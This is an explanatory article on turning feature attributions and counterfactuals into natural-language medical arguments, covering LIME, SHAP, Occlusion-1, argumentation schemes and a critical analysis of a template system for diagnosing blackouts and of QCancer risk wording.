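# Turning feature attributions and counterfactuals into natural-language arguments for medical predictions

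## What are feature attributions, counterfactuals and arguments?

A diagnostic prediction model takes in information about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, and returns a disease or the probability of one. Many such models are built with machine learning, in which a program derives a calculation from the records of past patients. The calculation is often too complicated for anyone to follow, and explanation methods are meant to help with this. Some identify which items of patient information (called features) affected a particular prediction, and by how much. Others identify changes to the patient's data that would have led to a different prediction. Both produce numbers and feature values, so a further group of methods turns these into sentences that argue for a diagnosis, roughly as one physician would to another.

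Physicians may need a model's prediction explained when they diagnose a blackout. The patient loses consciousness, falls, and has often recovered by the time a physician sees them. The main possible causes are syncope (a faint caused by a short drop in blood flow to the brain), an epileptic seizure, and a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) chose this problem for *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* because no single symptom reliably distinguishes these causes. Physicians have to reconstruct what happened and what triggered it. Suppose a model predicts syncope from that history. When the physician asks why, the software returns a bar chart or a list of changed values.

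Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, prepared a feature attribution and a counterfactual for interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands. They invented a data set of 200 intensive-care patients with five features, X1 to X5, and a model that predicts survival or death. The model predicts that patient 118 will survive. The feature attribution is a bar chart with one bar per feature. Each bar's colour shows the direction in which the feature pushed the prediction, and its length shows how much. X5 has the longest bar and pushed the prediction towards survival. The counterfactual is a two-row table. The first row holds the patient's original values, and the second shows that the model would have predicted death if X1 had been 2 instead of 4 and X3 had been 5 instead of 2.

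### Feature attributions

The bars in the chart are feature attributions: one number per feature, stating how much that feature moved this prediction and in which direction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several well-known methods share one form. Each approximates the model's output for a single case by a starting value plus a contribution from every feature that is present:

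$$g(z)=\phi_0+\phi_1z_1+\dots+\phi_Mz_M$$

Here each z is 1 if the feature keeps the patient's actual value and 0 if it counts as missing, and each φ is an attribution. The methods differ in how they compute the φs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates feature attributions by experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model they could query, without access to the model's internals. LIME first describes the case as a list of components that are present or absent, such as a patient's findings. It then makes altered copies of the case. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many of the present components to keep and which ones, then marks the rest as absent. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.

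The program then gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy that lacks one finding therefore counts for more than a copy that lacks ten. Next, the program fits a linear model, which is a sum with one coefficient per component, to the weighted copies. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared differences between the sum and the original model's predictions. A cap on the number of components keeps the result short enough to read. The remaining coefficients are the attributions. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and sneezing and headache count in favour of the prediction while the absence of fatigue counts against it. The method is called "local" because the sum describes how the model behaves near this one patient, so the same finding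 can have a different coefficient for the next.

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, and S runs through every group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the square bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The fraction in front weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the patient's features are revealed one at a time in random order. With three features, the empty group has weight 1/3, each of the two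 groups of one has 1/6, and the group of two has 1/3, so the weights sum to 1. The attribution is the average change that feature i brings over all possible orders.

Because of this averaging, the starting value plus all the attributions equals the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of the additive form that have this property, give zero to missing features, and never fall when a change to the model makes a feature's contribution larger. They also proved that a regression like LIME's yields the Shapley values if its distance weights are replaced with a particular set of other weights. A model with 15 features has 16,384 groups S for each feature, so programs often estimate the sum from a sample of groups. Programs also need a way to represent missing features, since most models cannot run with gaps in their input. One way is to average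 over values from other patients, and another is to fill the gap with values from a fixed reference patient. This choice sets the baseline, the reference point from which the attributions are measured.

Occlusion-1 is much simpler. It resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged, and records how much the output changes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave the procedure its name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the result corresponds to one of the differences in the Shapley sum, the one where every other feature is already in place.

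Changing one feature at a time can produce attributions that add up to more than the prediction itself. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, applied Occlusion-1 to QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk. Their fictitious patient is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily, has indigestion and difficulty swallowing, and has lost her appetite. The tool puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The baseline patient is a healthy 40-year-old woman who has never smoked or had any of these symptoms. Resetting difficulty swallowing to "no" lowers the risk by 30.8 percentage points. Resetting age lowers it by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and appetite by 11.3. These reductions add up to more than 110 points, although the total risk is below 32%, because the risk factors compound one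 another in this model. Removing one also removes much of the effect of the others, and Occlusion-1 counts that shared effect each time.

### Counterfactual explanations and a worked example

The table of changed values for patient 118 is a counterfactual explanation, which states feature changes that would have led the model to a different prediction. Programs use various methods to search for such changes, usually aiming for the smallest. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a standard reference for the idea, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) considered how explanations can help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

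An invented model with two signs, A and B, shows how attributions and counterfactuals relate. Each sign is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its score is 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B, and the model predicts the disease when the score is at least 0.50.

| Signs present | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 0.10 | No disease |
| B only | 0.40 | No disease |
| A only | 0.60 | Disease |
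| A and B (the patient) | 0.90 | Disease |

The patient has both signs and scores 0.90. Occlusion-1 gives A 0.50, because removing A lowers the score to 0.40, and gives B 0.30, because removing B lowers it to 0.60. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the signs can be added. Adding A first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, and adding it second raises it from 0.40 to 0.90. The rise is 0.50 both times, and for B it is 0.30 both times. LIME fits an additive model, and the model being explained is also additive, so LIME recovers the same two numbers if it has enough copies and no penalty that shrinks the coefficients. The methods agree because A and B do not affect each other's contribution. Adding both contributions to the score without either sign gives the patient's score, 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.90.

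Unlike the attributions, the counterfactual depends on the threshold. Without A, the score is 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so the prediction changes. Without B, the score is 0.60, and the model still predicts the disease. "Had sign A been absent, the model would not have predicted the disease" is therefore a correct counterfactual explanation, but the same sentence about B is false, even though B accounts for a third of the score.

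These numbers depend on the baseline. Suppose SHAP measures from the average patient instead, in a population where half the people have A and half, independently, have B. For the same model and patient, the starting value becomes 0.50 and the attributions shrink to 0.25 and 0.15.

### Arguments

An argument consists of one or more statements, the premises, given in support of another, the conclusion. Liedeker and colleagues used fixed sentence templates to turn model output into arguments. One of these concludes, roughly, that the patient very likely has syncope because the episodes occur only while the patient is standing or walking, and lying down can ease the symptoms. The two clauses after "because" are the premises. Neither premise connects posture with fainting, so the reader has to supply a rule, for example that blackouts that occur only when a person is upright, and ease on lying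 down, generally indicate syncope. Argumentation theorists call this kind of rule a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and everyday arguments often leave it out.

The syncope sentence fits a pattern called argument from sign. This is one of 65 common forms of argument, each with slots for the details of a case, that Walton, Reed and Macagno collected in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) illustrates argument from sign with two hikers who see tracks on a trail and conclude that a bear has passed.

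| Part of the scheme | In general | In the syncope argument |
|---|---|---|
| Minor premise | The sign is present in this case | Episodes occur only when upright; lying down can ease them |
| Major premise (warrant) | Where the sign is present, the condition generally is too | Such episodes generally indicate syncope (unstated) |
| Conclusion | The condition is present in this case | The patient very likely has syncope |

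Arguments of this kind are defeasible, meaning that a reader may accept the conclusion on the present evidence and withdraw it when new evidence arrives. The bear tracks, for example, might turn out to be fake. In a case report that Liedeker and colleagues published with their study, a physician had read the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as possibly typical of epilepsy. A review found that the suspicious waves were compatible with ordinary drowsiness, so they no longer counted as evidence of epilepsy.

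Causal knowledge alone does not remove this weakness, because diagnosis usually means inferring causes from their effects. *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017) uses the old example that fever causes fast breathing. If a man had a fever, one may conclude that he must have breathed fast, but if he is breathing fast, one may conclude only that he might have a fever, because fast breathing has other causes too.

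Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions about where arguments of that form tend to fail. If someone asks one, the argument stops supporting its conclusion until its proponent answers. For the syncope argument, a colleague could ask whether the premises are true. The answer isn't obvious, because in the same case report the dizziness began while the patient sat playing Monopoly, and the blackout came only after the patient had stood up. The colleague could also ask how reliably the sign goes with syncope, or whether another condition would explain it equally well. The last question leads to a related scheme, argument from best explanation. *A classification system for argumentation schemes* (Walton and Macagno, 2015) gives a version in which one premise is that no alternative explanation offered so far is as satisfactory. A physician who rules out epilepsy before settling on syncope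 supplies that premise.

### Explaining a prediction and justifying a diagnosis

The word "because" in the syncope sentence can explain the model, meaning that these features raised the score for syncope, or justify a belief about the patient, meaning that these findings are good grounds for thinking that the patient has syncope. Attributions and counterfactuals provide material for explaining the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) lists the questions about a model's calculation that explanations of single predictions answer, such as which feature mattered most to the output and what minimal change to the input would alter it. Justifying a belief about the patient requires the warrant, a piece of medical knowledge that is not in the chart.

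A correct explanation of a model's prediction can give no reason to believe the diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in the data used to train and check a model, through an accident in how the data were assembled. For a model that relies on that correlation, "the model predicted the disease because of the patient's ID number" would be a correct explanation, but it would be no evidence that the patient is ill. They count this as an advantage of explanations, since a developer who sees the ID number in the list knows at once that something is wrong. Conversely, a finding may be excellent evidence for a disease even though the model doesn't use it.

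Counterfactuals can be misread in the same way. "If the EEG had shown epileptic activity, the diagnosis would have been epilepsy" sounds like a claim about how epilepsy works, but the method establishes only what the model would have output. Röber and colleagues point out that changing a prediction is different from changing reality. If a model has learned that patients on a certain drug die more often, removing the drug from the record may lower the predicted risk, even though stopping the drug may kill the patient.

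### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing software, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the prediction, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. The ID-number explanation is faithful, but a physician would find it absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg give the opposite example of programs that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones. Their output tends to sound right, but nothing in the training ties it to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when much depends on the decision, as when a judge takes such an explanation for the real grounds of a prediction that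 a defendant will reoffend.

They conclude that asking people whether an explanation is good cannot measure faithfulness. People who need the explanation do not know how the model reached its output, so they can only compare the explanation with what they would have expected. A neurologist who approves of the syncope sentence has confirmed only that it makes medical sense. Checking whether the sentence describes the model correctly requires testing the model, for instance by deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes.

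Better decisions do not prove that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations, reject the others, and make fewer errors, even though none of the highlights showed how the model made its predictions. The example is artificial, but a weaker form of this effect occurs whenever explanations happen to look better for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

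Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so almost any method will be unfaithful in some cases. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

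## How does a template turn model output into an argument?

Liedeker and colleagues built the system that produced the syncope sentence for a study with eight physicians. A Bayesian network predicts the diagnosis, two explanation methods select features, and templates with empty slots turn those features into sentences. The published description covers most of the steps from patient record to finished argument, but it omits a few that affect how far one can rely on the sentences.

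### Three causes of a blackout

The medical term for a blackout is transient loss of consciousness. The person loses awareness spontaneously, not because of a blow to the head, and recovers completely. Syncope, epileptic seizures and psychogenic non-epileptic seizures account for over 90% of the cases with an identifiable cause, according to Wardrope's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Using phenomenology and semiology to support the differential diagnosis of transient loss of consciousness*.

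Syncope occurs when a fall in blood pressure reduces blood flow to the brain. The usual cause is a reflex, which pain or strong emotion can trigger. In other patients, blood pressure falls when they stand up, often because of medication, or the heart suddenly pumps too little blood. An epileptic seizure comes from excessive or abnormally synchronised activity of nerve cells in the brain. A psychogenic non-epileptic seizure lacks this activity. Clinicians regard this type of seizure as an involuntary response to a situation, sensation, memory or emotion, and many now call it a functional or dissociative seizure.

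Confusing the three can do serious harm. More than 30% of people with syncope from a heart problem die within a year. In Britain, someone whose harmless faint is misdiagnosed as an epileptic seizure cannot legally drive for at least six months. Patients with psychogenic seizures wait a median of four to seven years for the right diagnosis, and some receive dangerous treatment for epilepsy in the meantime. Estimates of the misdiagnosis rate range from 20 to 30%. Wardrope followed 178 people after a first blackout and found that the first clinician's diagnosis matched the experts' later diagnosis in 67.4% of cases.

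Tests done after the patient has recovered are often inconclusive. A witness would help, since the patient was unconscious for part of the event, but only 46 of the 178 patients could name one who was able to fill in a questionnaire. Wardrope examined 35 symptoms that patients reported, and none had both sensitivity and specificity above 80% for any of the three conditions. For instance, confusion after the attack occurred in 69% of the patients with epilepsy but also in about 40% of the others.

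The meaning of a finding can also depend on the findings that accompany it. Palpitations with pallor and sweating may suggest syncope, whereas palpitations with a fear of dying point to a psychogenic seizure. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that when no finding is decisive, physicians have to combine several weak arguments for one diagnosis with reasons against the alternatives. They designed one of their templates to imitate the reasoning against alternatives.

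### From letters and questionnaires to a network

The project began with 32 anonymised outpatient letters from the epilepsy centre of a university hospital in Bochum, Germany. Ten of the patients had epileptic seizures, 11 had syncope and 11 had psychogenic seizures. Annotations on each letter gave the correct diagnosis and marked the characteristics whose presence or absence supported or opposed one of the three conditions.

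Because 32 patients are too few to train a useful model, Liedeker and colleagues added questionnaire data from *Machine learning as a diagnostic decision aid for patients with transient loss of consciousness* (Wardrope, Jamnadas-Khoda, Broadhurst and colleagues, 2020). That study recruited 300 patients with proven diagnoses, 100 for each condition. The questionnaires had 86 questions about the attacks for patients and 31 for witnesses, which together make up the 117 features that Liedeker and colleagues count. Witnesses replied for 249 of the patients.

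Wardrope and colleagues used a random forest to find a much shorter list. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the patients, that vote on the diagnosis. According to Wardrope's thesis, which reprints the study, the researchers first converted answers on a scale from "always" to "never" into yes or no. They trained a forest of 1,000 trees and ranked each feature by how much the forest's errors increased when they shuffled that feature's values among the patients. They then dropped the least important fifth of the features, trained a new forest on the rest, and repeated this until few features remained.

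The error was lowest with 36 features. Twenty are symptoms patients reported, such as déjà vu or feeling hot or cold. Ten are signs witnesses saw, such as limp limbs or a pale face, and six come from the patient's medical history, such as chest pain or a brain tumour. A forest using these features classified 74 of 86 test patients (86.0%) correctly.

Liedeker and colleagues did not use this forest. They took the 36 features and built a Bayesian network, sorting the variables by hand into three layers. Risk factors are at the top, the diseases in the middle and symptoms at the bottom. Each variable is a node with two values, present or absent, and arrows run from risk factors to the diseases they cause and from diseases to their symptoms. In a network of this shape, the probability of any complete combination of risk factors r, diseases d and symptoms s is a product with one term per node:

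$$P(r,d,s)=\prod_i P(r_i)\;\prod_j P(d_j\mid \text{its risk factors})\;\prod_k P(s_k\mid \text{its diseases})$$

The researchers drew the structure themselves and estimated the probabilities from the data. One of these would be the probability of limp limbs in a patient with syncope.

The program makes a diagnosis by working backwards from the findings to the diseases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has exactly one of the three conditions, each equally likely at first. Limp limbs occur in 80% of patients with syncope and in 20% of those with either of the other two. If a witness reports limp limbs, the probability of syncope rises from 1/3 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), which is 2/3. Further findings update this probability in the same way.

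Liedeker and colleagues do not report how often their network is right. The nearest figure is for an earlier network with 35 variables. In *Dynamic Feature Selection in AI-based Diagnostic Decision Support for Epilepsy* (2023), Liedeker and Cimiano tested it on 177 patients from the questionnaire data, and it predicted the correct diagnosis for 80.23% of them when it had all the answers. When a program chose each patient's next question and stopped once the diagnosis was nearly certain, the network needed 12.5 answers on average, and accuracy fell only to 79.10%. A network of this kind can therefore work with an incomplete record, which is useful when the source is a letter rather than a questionnaire. However, Liedeker and colleagues do not explain in the later paper how they matched the remarks in a letter to the network's variables.

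The earlier figure may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the ten cases in the physician study came from the same 32 letters that went into the training data, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention holding back any patients for testing, so the network's probabilities may already have reflected the correct diagnosis of every case it was used to explain. Second, most of the questionnaire patients had had attacks for many years. When Wardrope applied a forest trained on such patients' answers to people who had just had a first blackout, it was right for 75.8% of them but recognised only 12 of the 32 with epilepsy.

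### From the network to a list of features

Researchers can inspect a Bayesian network directly and have developed ways to extract arguments from its structure, which a later section covers. *A Prototype of an Interactive Clinical Decision Support System with Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), by Liedeker and Cimiano, included two explanation methods made for such networks, alongside SHAP values. For the physician study, Liedeker and colleagues instead chose LIME and a counterfactual search. Both can explain the network's predictions using only its inputs and outputs, so the same approach would work with a different kind of model.

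LIME's output here is a ranking of the features that most influenced the predicted diagnosis. For counterfactuals, the researchers used Alibi Explain, an open-source Python library, to obtain one set of changed feature values for each of the two rival diagnoses. They don't report the search method or its settings.

At this point the system has pairs such as "limp limbs: present". Liedeker and colleagues write that they used these pairs "in conjunction with the annotations from the outpatient letters" to fill the templates. They give only one rule for combining the two sources, and it is for the attribution template.

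### The three templates

In the outlines below, X is the predicted diagnosis, and Y and Z are its rivals. The physicians read the sentences in German.

| Template | Outline of the wording | Source of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Because [feature 1] is [A] and [feature 2] is [B], the most likely diagnosis is X. | The two highest-ranked LIME features, subject to replacement |
| Counterfactual | If [feature 1] were [A] and [feature 2] were [B], the most likely diagnosis would be Y. (A similar sentence follows for Z.) | Alibi Explain |
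| Exclusion | Because [feature 1] is [A] and [feature 2] is [B], Y is very probably not the diagnosis. (A similar sentence follows for Z.) | Not reported |

Every sentence includes exactly two features. Liedeker and colleagues considered this enough to avoid oversimplifying while still being easy to understand, and they cite two earlier studies in support. One was their own group's *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024), which measured how an explanation's complexity affects its perceived value, including how plausible and satisfying people find it. Because the limit is based on what suits readers, a sentence includes two features whether the prediction depends on five findings or only one.

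Under the replacement rule, Liedeker and colleagues dropped any feature that LIME ranked highly but the medical experts had not listed beforehand as relevant to the diagnosis, and used a lower-ranked feature from the experts' list instead. For example, one of the 36 features is whether the patient wants to know what happened during the blackout. Suppose that for a patient with predicted syncope, LIME gives this feature a weight of 0.20, limp limbs 0.15 and a pale face 0.10, but the experts had listed only the last two. The finished sentence would be "Because the limbs go limp and the face turns pale, the most likely diagnosis is syncope," with no sign that the most influential feature is missing.

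The rule keeps medically odd reasons out of the arguments, but it also changes what they convey about the model, a problem discussed in the later section on faithfulness. Liedeker and colleagues don't publish the experts' lists or the number of replacements, so replacements could have occurred in anywhere from one to all ten of the cases.

The two-feature limit causes a different problem for counterfactuals. Suppose a patient's predicted diagnosis would switch from syncope to epilepsy only if three findings changed together. The template has room for only two, and a sentence with any two of them would be false. Liedeker and colleagues do not report whether they restricted the search to two changes or shortened longer results. They also do not report checking each sentence by changing only the two named values in the network's input and confirming that the named rival diagnosis then ranked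 first. With two sentences for each of ten cases, this check would have taken 20 runs.

The researchers give a rationale for the exclusion template but don't explain how its features are chosen. Physicians often diagnose by listing several hypotheses and discarding those that the evidence does not support, and the template follows this pattern. A program could run LIME on the probability of the rival diagnosis and select the features that lower it most. It could also reverse a counterfactual, so that "if the EEG were abnormal, it would be epilepsy" becomes "because the EEG is normal, it is not epilepsy". Or the researchers could have used the characteristics that the letters' annotations mark as evidence against the rival diagnosis. These methods can give different reasons for the same patient, and only the first two depend on the network.

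### The Monopoly case

The study's appendix contains a set of arguments and one case report, about the patient who became dizzy during a game of Monopoly. After standing up to go to the toilet, the patient felt weak at the knees, blacked out and fell. Witnesses said the patient was unconscious for well under 20 seconds and made no abnormal movements. The patient quickly knew where they were again. A similar event about a year earlier had also involved cramping fingers and rapid breathing. The patient had no family history of epilepsy or other known risk factors for it. Neither the new EEG nor the reinterpreted older one showed activity typical of epilepsy.

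The system predicted syncope. The table paraphrases the generated sentences and adds what a reader has to supply.

| Sentence | Premises given | Conclusion given | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Episodes occur only while standing or walking; lying down can ease them | Syncope is very likely | Blackouts with this pattern are generally syncope |
| Counterfactual, psychogenic seizure | With clear provoking factors and a strongly fluctuating course, this would be the most likely diagnosis | None | Without these features, a psychogenic seizure is unlikely |
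| Counterfactual, epileptic seizure | With epilepsy-specific EEG activity, and episodes that did not start only when upright, this would be the most likely diagnosis | None | Without these features, an epileptic seizure is unlikely |
| Exclusion, epileptic seizure | No clear provoking factors; no epilepsy-specific EEG activity | An epileptic seizure is very unlikely | Epileptic seizures rarely occur without these features |
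| Exclusion, psychogenic seizure | No known psychiatric history; no uncoordinated movements | A psychogenic seizure is very unlikely | Psychogenic seizures rarely occur without these features |

The rule behind the attribution sentence has good medical support. NICE, which advises the health service in England, lists three groups of features that suggest an ordinary faint in its guideline *Transient loss of consciousness ('blackouts') in over 16s*: posture, provoking factors and warning symptoms such as sweating. Under posture it names prolonged standing and earlier episodes that lying down prevented. But NICE adds the condition that nothing about the case suggests another diagnosis. The attribution sentence doesn't cover other diagnoses, so the exclusion sentences are meant to show that this condition holds.

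The reader has to add more to the counterfactual sentences, because neither mentions syncope. To use them as an argument for syncope, the reader has to add that the patient lacks the features in the "if" clause and conclude that the rival diagnosis is wrong. That step is logically invalid. Epileptic activity in the EEG might be enough for a diagnosis of epilepsy, but a patient without it could still have epilepsy, since other findings could lead to the same diagnosis. The missing rule has to close this gap. The sentences can explain the model without the rule, as long as the network gives the stated diagnosis when the two values change.

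Even the exclusion sentences do not establish syncope by themselves. They rule out the other two conditions, each with high probability, and the reader must infer that syncope is the cause. This inference works only if the list of candidate causes is complete. The list is nearly complete for patients with blackouts in general, but neither the network nor the templates include the remaining causes.

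The features in the exclusion sentences also hint at how the unreported calculation was done. If the researchers had simply reversed the counterfactuals, both kinds of sentence would use the same features. The two epilepsy sentences share the EEG finding, but one adds posture and the other adds provoking factors. The two sentences for psychogenic seizures share no features. At least some of the exclusion features must therefore have come from somewhere else.

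None of the 36 variables from the questionnaire study is an EEG result, relief on lying down or a psychiatric history, yet all three appear in the generated arguments. LIME can rank only the model's inputs, and a counterfactual search can change only those inputs. Liedeker and colleagues describe the network as containing the 36 variables and mention no additions. If there were none, those premises cannot have come from the explanation methods and most likely came from the annotations in the letters. The sentence that begins with a change to the EEG could not be tested on such a network, since there would be no EEG value to change.

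Some of the premises match the case report better than others. The EEG finding is correct. "Only while standing or walking" fits the blackout but not the dizziness before it. The absence of uncoordinated movements fits a witness account with no abnormal movements. The case report has no entry for psychiatric history, so "none known" may mean that a physician asked and found nothing or that nobody wrote anything down, and a template treats both as "absent".

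The source of relief on lying down is harder to identify. The printed case report doesn't mention it, but two physicians included something similar in the explanations they wrote before seeing the generated arguments. Both wrote that the episodes occurred only while standing and walking. P2 also listed provoking factors and the possibility of stopping an episode by lying down, while P3 wrote that sitting down could ease the episodes. The participants may have read a fuller version of the report, or the appendix may pair the case report with arguments about another patient, although its caption presents them as belonging to the same case.

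Both physicians relied on posture and relief, the same two features as in the attribution sentence, and both also left out the medical rule, which would be obvious to a neurologist. Neither used the brief unconsciousness or the quick recovery, which Wardrope describes as characteristic of syncope and which the generated sentences also omit. Participants rated attribution highest of the three kinds of argument, and a later section examines those ratings.

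P2 gives provoking factors as a reason for diagnosing syncope, but one premise of the exclusion argument is that there were no clear provoking factors. The counterfactual for a psychogenic seizure also implies that there were none. This contradiction doesn't depend on the printed case report, because the explanations and the generated arguments concern the same patient.

The two sides may have meant different things by the term. Wardrope includes changes of posture among the triggers of reflex syncope, so standing up from the game would count. NICE lists posture separately and gives pain or a medical procedure as examples of provoking factors. The case report has no such factor. The template cannot show which meaning applies because its slot holds only a feature's name and value.

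Even if the premise is true, it is a poor reason for ruling out epilepsy. The argument would need the unstated rule that epileptic seizures usually have clear provoking factors. But one of the standard criteria for epilepsy that Wardrope gives is at least two unprovoked seizures more than 24 hours apart. "Unprovoked" there mainly means without an acute cause such as an infection or injury, so the terms do not match exactly, but the criterion does not support the rule. In the NICE guideline, provoking factors count towards a faint, so their absence removes a reason to diagnose syncope. A physician could spot this problem from medical knowledge alone, but would need the system's intermediate output to find out whether the premise came from the network or from an annotation.

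## What must be decided to put attributions into words?

An attribution method returns a number for every feature, but the blackout templates name exactly two features per sentence and print no numbers. Anyone who turns attributions into text must decide how many features to name, in what order, and whether to include those that count against the prediction. They must also choose a baseline, whether to express attributions in numbers or words, and how to describe symptoms the patient does not have.

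Developers of medical systems have settled these points in different ways. Rago and colleagues wrote text explanations for QCancer, the cancer-risk calculator. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues explained predictions of an inflammatory fatty liver disease that doctors diagnose most accurately with a biopsy (*On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, 2025). Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai designed phrases for a tool that doctors and patients in Swedish spine clinics use together when considering surgery (*From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations*, 2025). Torri's master's thesis, *Textual eXplanations for intuitive Machine Learning* (2021), covers predictions of heart disease and diabetes.

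### Percentages in the QCancer text

QCancer predicts a 31.90% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer for the fictitious 65-year-old smoker. The text explanation lists six features and the change that Occlusion-1 assigns to each. Its first line reads "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". The last column below shows 31.90 minus each change, which is the risk QCancer would predict if that feature alone were set to its baseline value.

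| Feature | Change given in the text | Predicted risk with this feature at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | increased by 30.793% | 1.1% |
| Age 65 | increased by 28.743% | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | increased by 22.111% | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | increased by 17.675% | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | increased by 11.287% | 20.6% |
| Body mass index (BMI) 30.643 | decreased by 2.164% | 34.1% |

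The changes are in percentage points, but the text labels them with a plain percent sign. In ordinary English, a risk that has increased by 30.793% is about 1.31 times what it was before. On that reading, the woman's risk without difficulty swallowing would be 24.4%, and the symptom would seem to contribute only modestly. Her risk without it would actually be 1.1%, so the symptom makes her risk about 29 times as high.

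Readers may also try to add up the changes. The total, with BMI subtracted, is about 108 points because Occlusion-1 counts effects shared between features more than once. The overlap is large here, since all the other features together produce a risk of only 1.1% without difficulty swallowing.

A smaller invented case shows how SHAP avoids the double counting. Suppose the baseline risk is 1% and each of two symptoms multiplies it by five, so a patient with both has a risk of 25%. Resetting either symptom lowers the risk to 5%. Occlusion-1 therefore gives each symptom 20 points, 40 in total, although the patient is only 24 points above the baseline. SHAP averages the 4 points a symptom adds when it is added first (from 1% to 5%) and the 20 it adds when it is added second (from 5% to 25%). Each symptom gets 12 points, which add up to the full 24.

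SHAP values can be added, but they are hard to put into a sentence, because a faithful sentence about the 12 points would have to mention an average over different combinations of symptoms. Rago and colleagues could not find a wording that was both accurate and manageable, so they showed SHAP values only as a chart. Babakov and colleagues do write sentences from SHAP values, as does Torri, but both use the values only to select and arrange the features and leave them out of the text.

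Occlusion-1 could simply be reworded to avoid both misreadings: "Without difficulty swallowing, her predicted risk would be 1.1% instead of 31.9%." Readers would be unlikely to add up a list of such sentences. The rewording also makes the result easier to compare with the 3% risk at which NICE guidance recommends referral for suspected cancer. Resetting difficulty swallowing is the only single change in the table that brings the woman's predicted risk below 3%. Alternatively, the original text could be kept and a warning added. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a general version of this, in which a second explanation is added to prevent the wrong conclusions readers are likely to draw from the first.

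### How many features to name

The QCancer text shows the six features with the largest attributions. These cover everything for this patient, because her other features match the baseline and so have no effect. A sentence with only the top two, difficulty swallowing and age, would have covered about 53% of the total absolute change in the table. Adding a third would have raised this to 72%. *NEURON* (2026), which uses a language model to write explanations, calls a similar measure for SHAP values "SHAP-mass coverage". This kind of measure can show how much a short text leaves out, but not how much a reader wants to know.

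Naming a fixed number of features suits some patients better than others, since a prediction may depend on one dominant finding or on eight weak ones. Babakov and colleagues let the number vary. Their program divides the features into those that raise the predicted risk and those that lower it. It adds up the absolute SHAP values in each group and names only the features that account for more than 5% of their group's total. Babakov and colleagues chose the 5% threshold by hand.

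Berman and colleagues studied how many reasons doctors give in conversation. They searched transcripts of 220 Norwegian consultations and a Swedish textbook on talking with patients, and analysed two dialogues from each source. Speakers in these dialogues supported a claim with at most three facts, so the spinal-surgery tool shows up to three factors in favour of a good outcome and up to three against, with a button for more. Four dialogues are weak evidence for a limit of three, but the exact number matters less because users can see more factors.

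The designers of the blackout templates cite a non-medical study for their limit of two. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues recruited 280 people online to rate explanations of a model that predicts credit risk. Each participant rated eight examples of one kind of explanation: a "because" sentence built from LIME's top features, a counterfactual, or a more complicated sentence that began with "even if". The examples named one, two or three features.

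Across all three kinds, raters found single-feature explanations understandable in fewer than 75% of ratings and two-feature explanations understandable in more than 80%. Explanations with three features were rated understandable slightly less often than those with two. The share of ratings indicating sufficient detail rose with each added feature, from about 35% with one to 50% with two and 60% with three. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues concluded that explanations of medium complexity work best.

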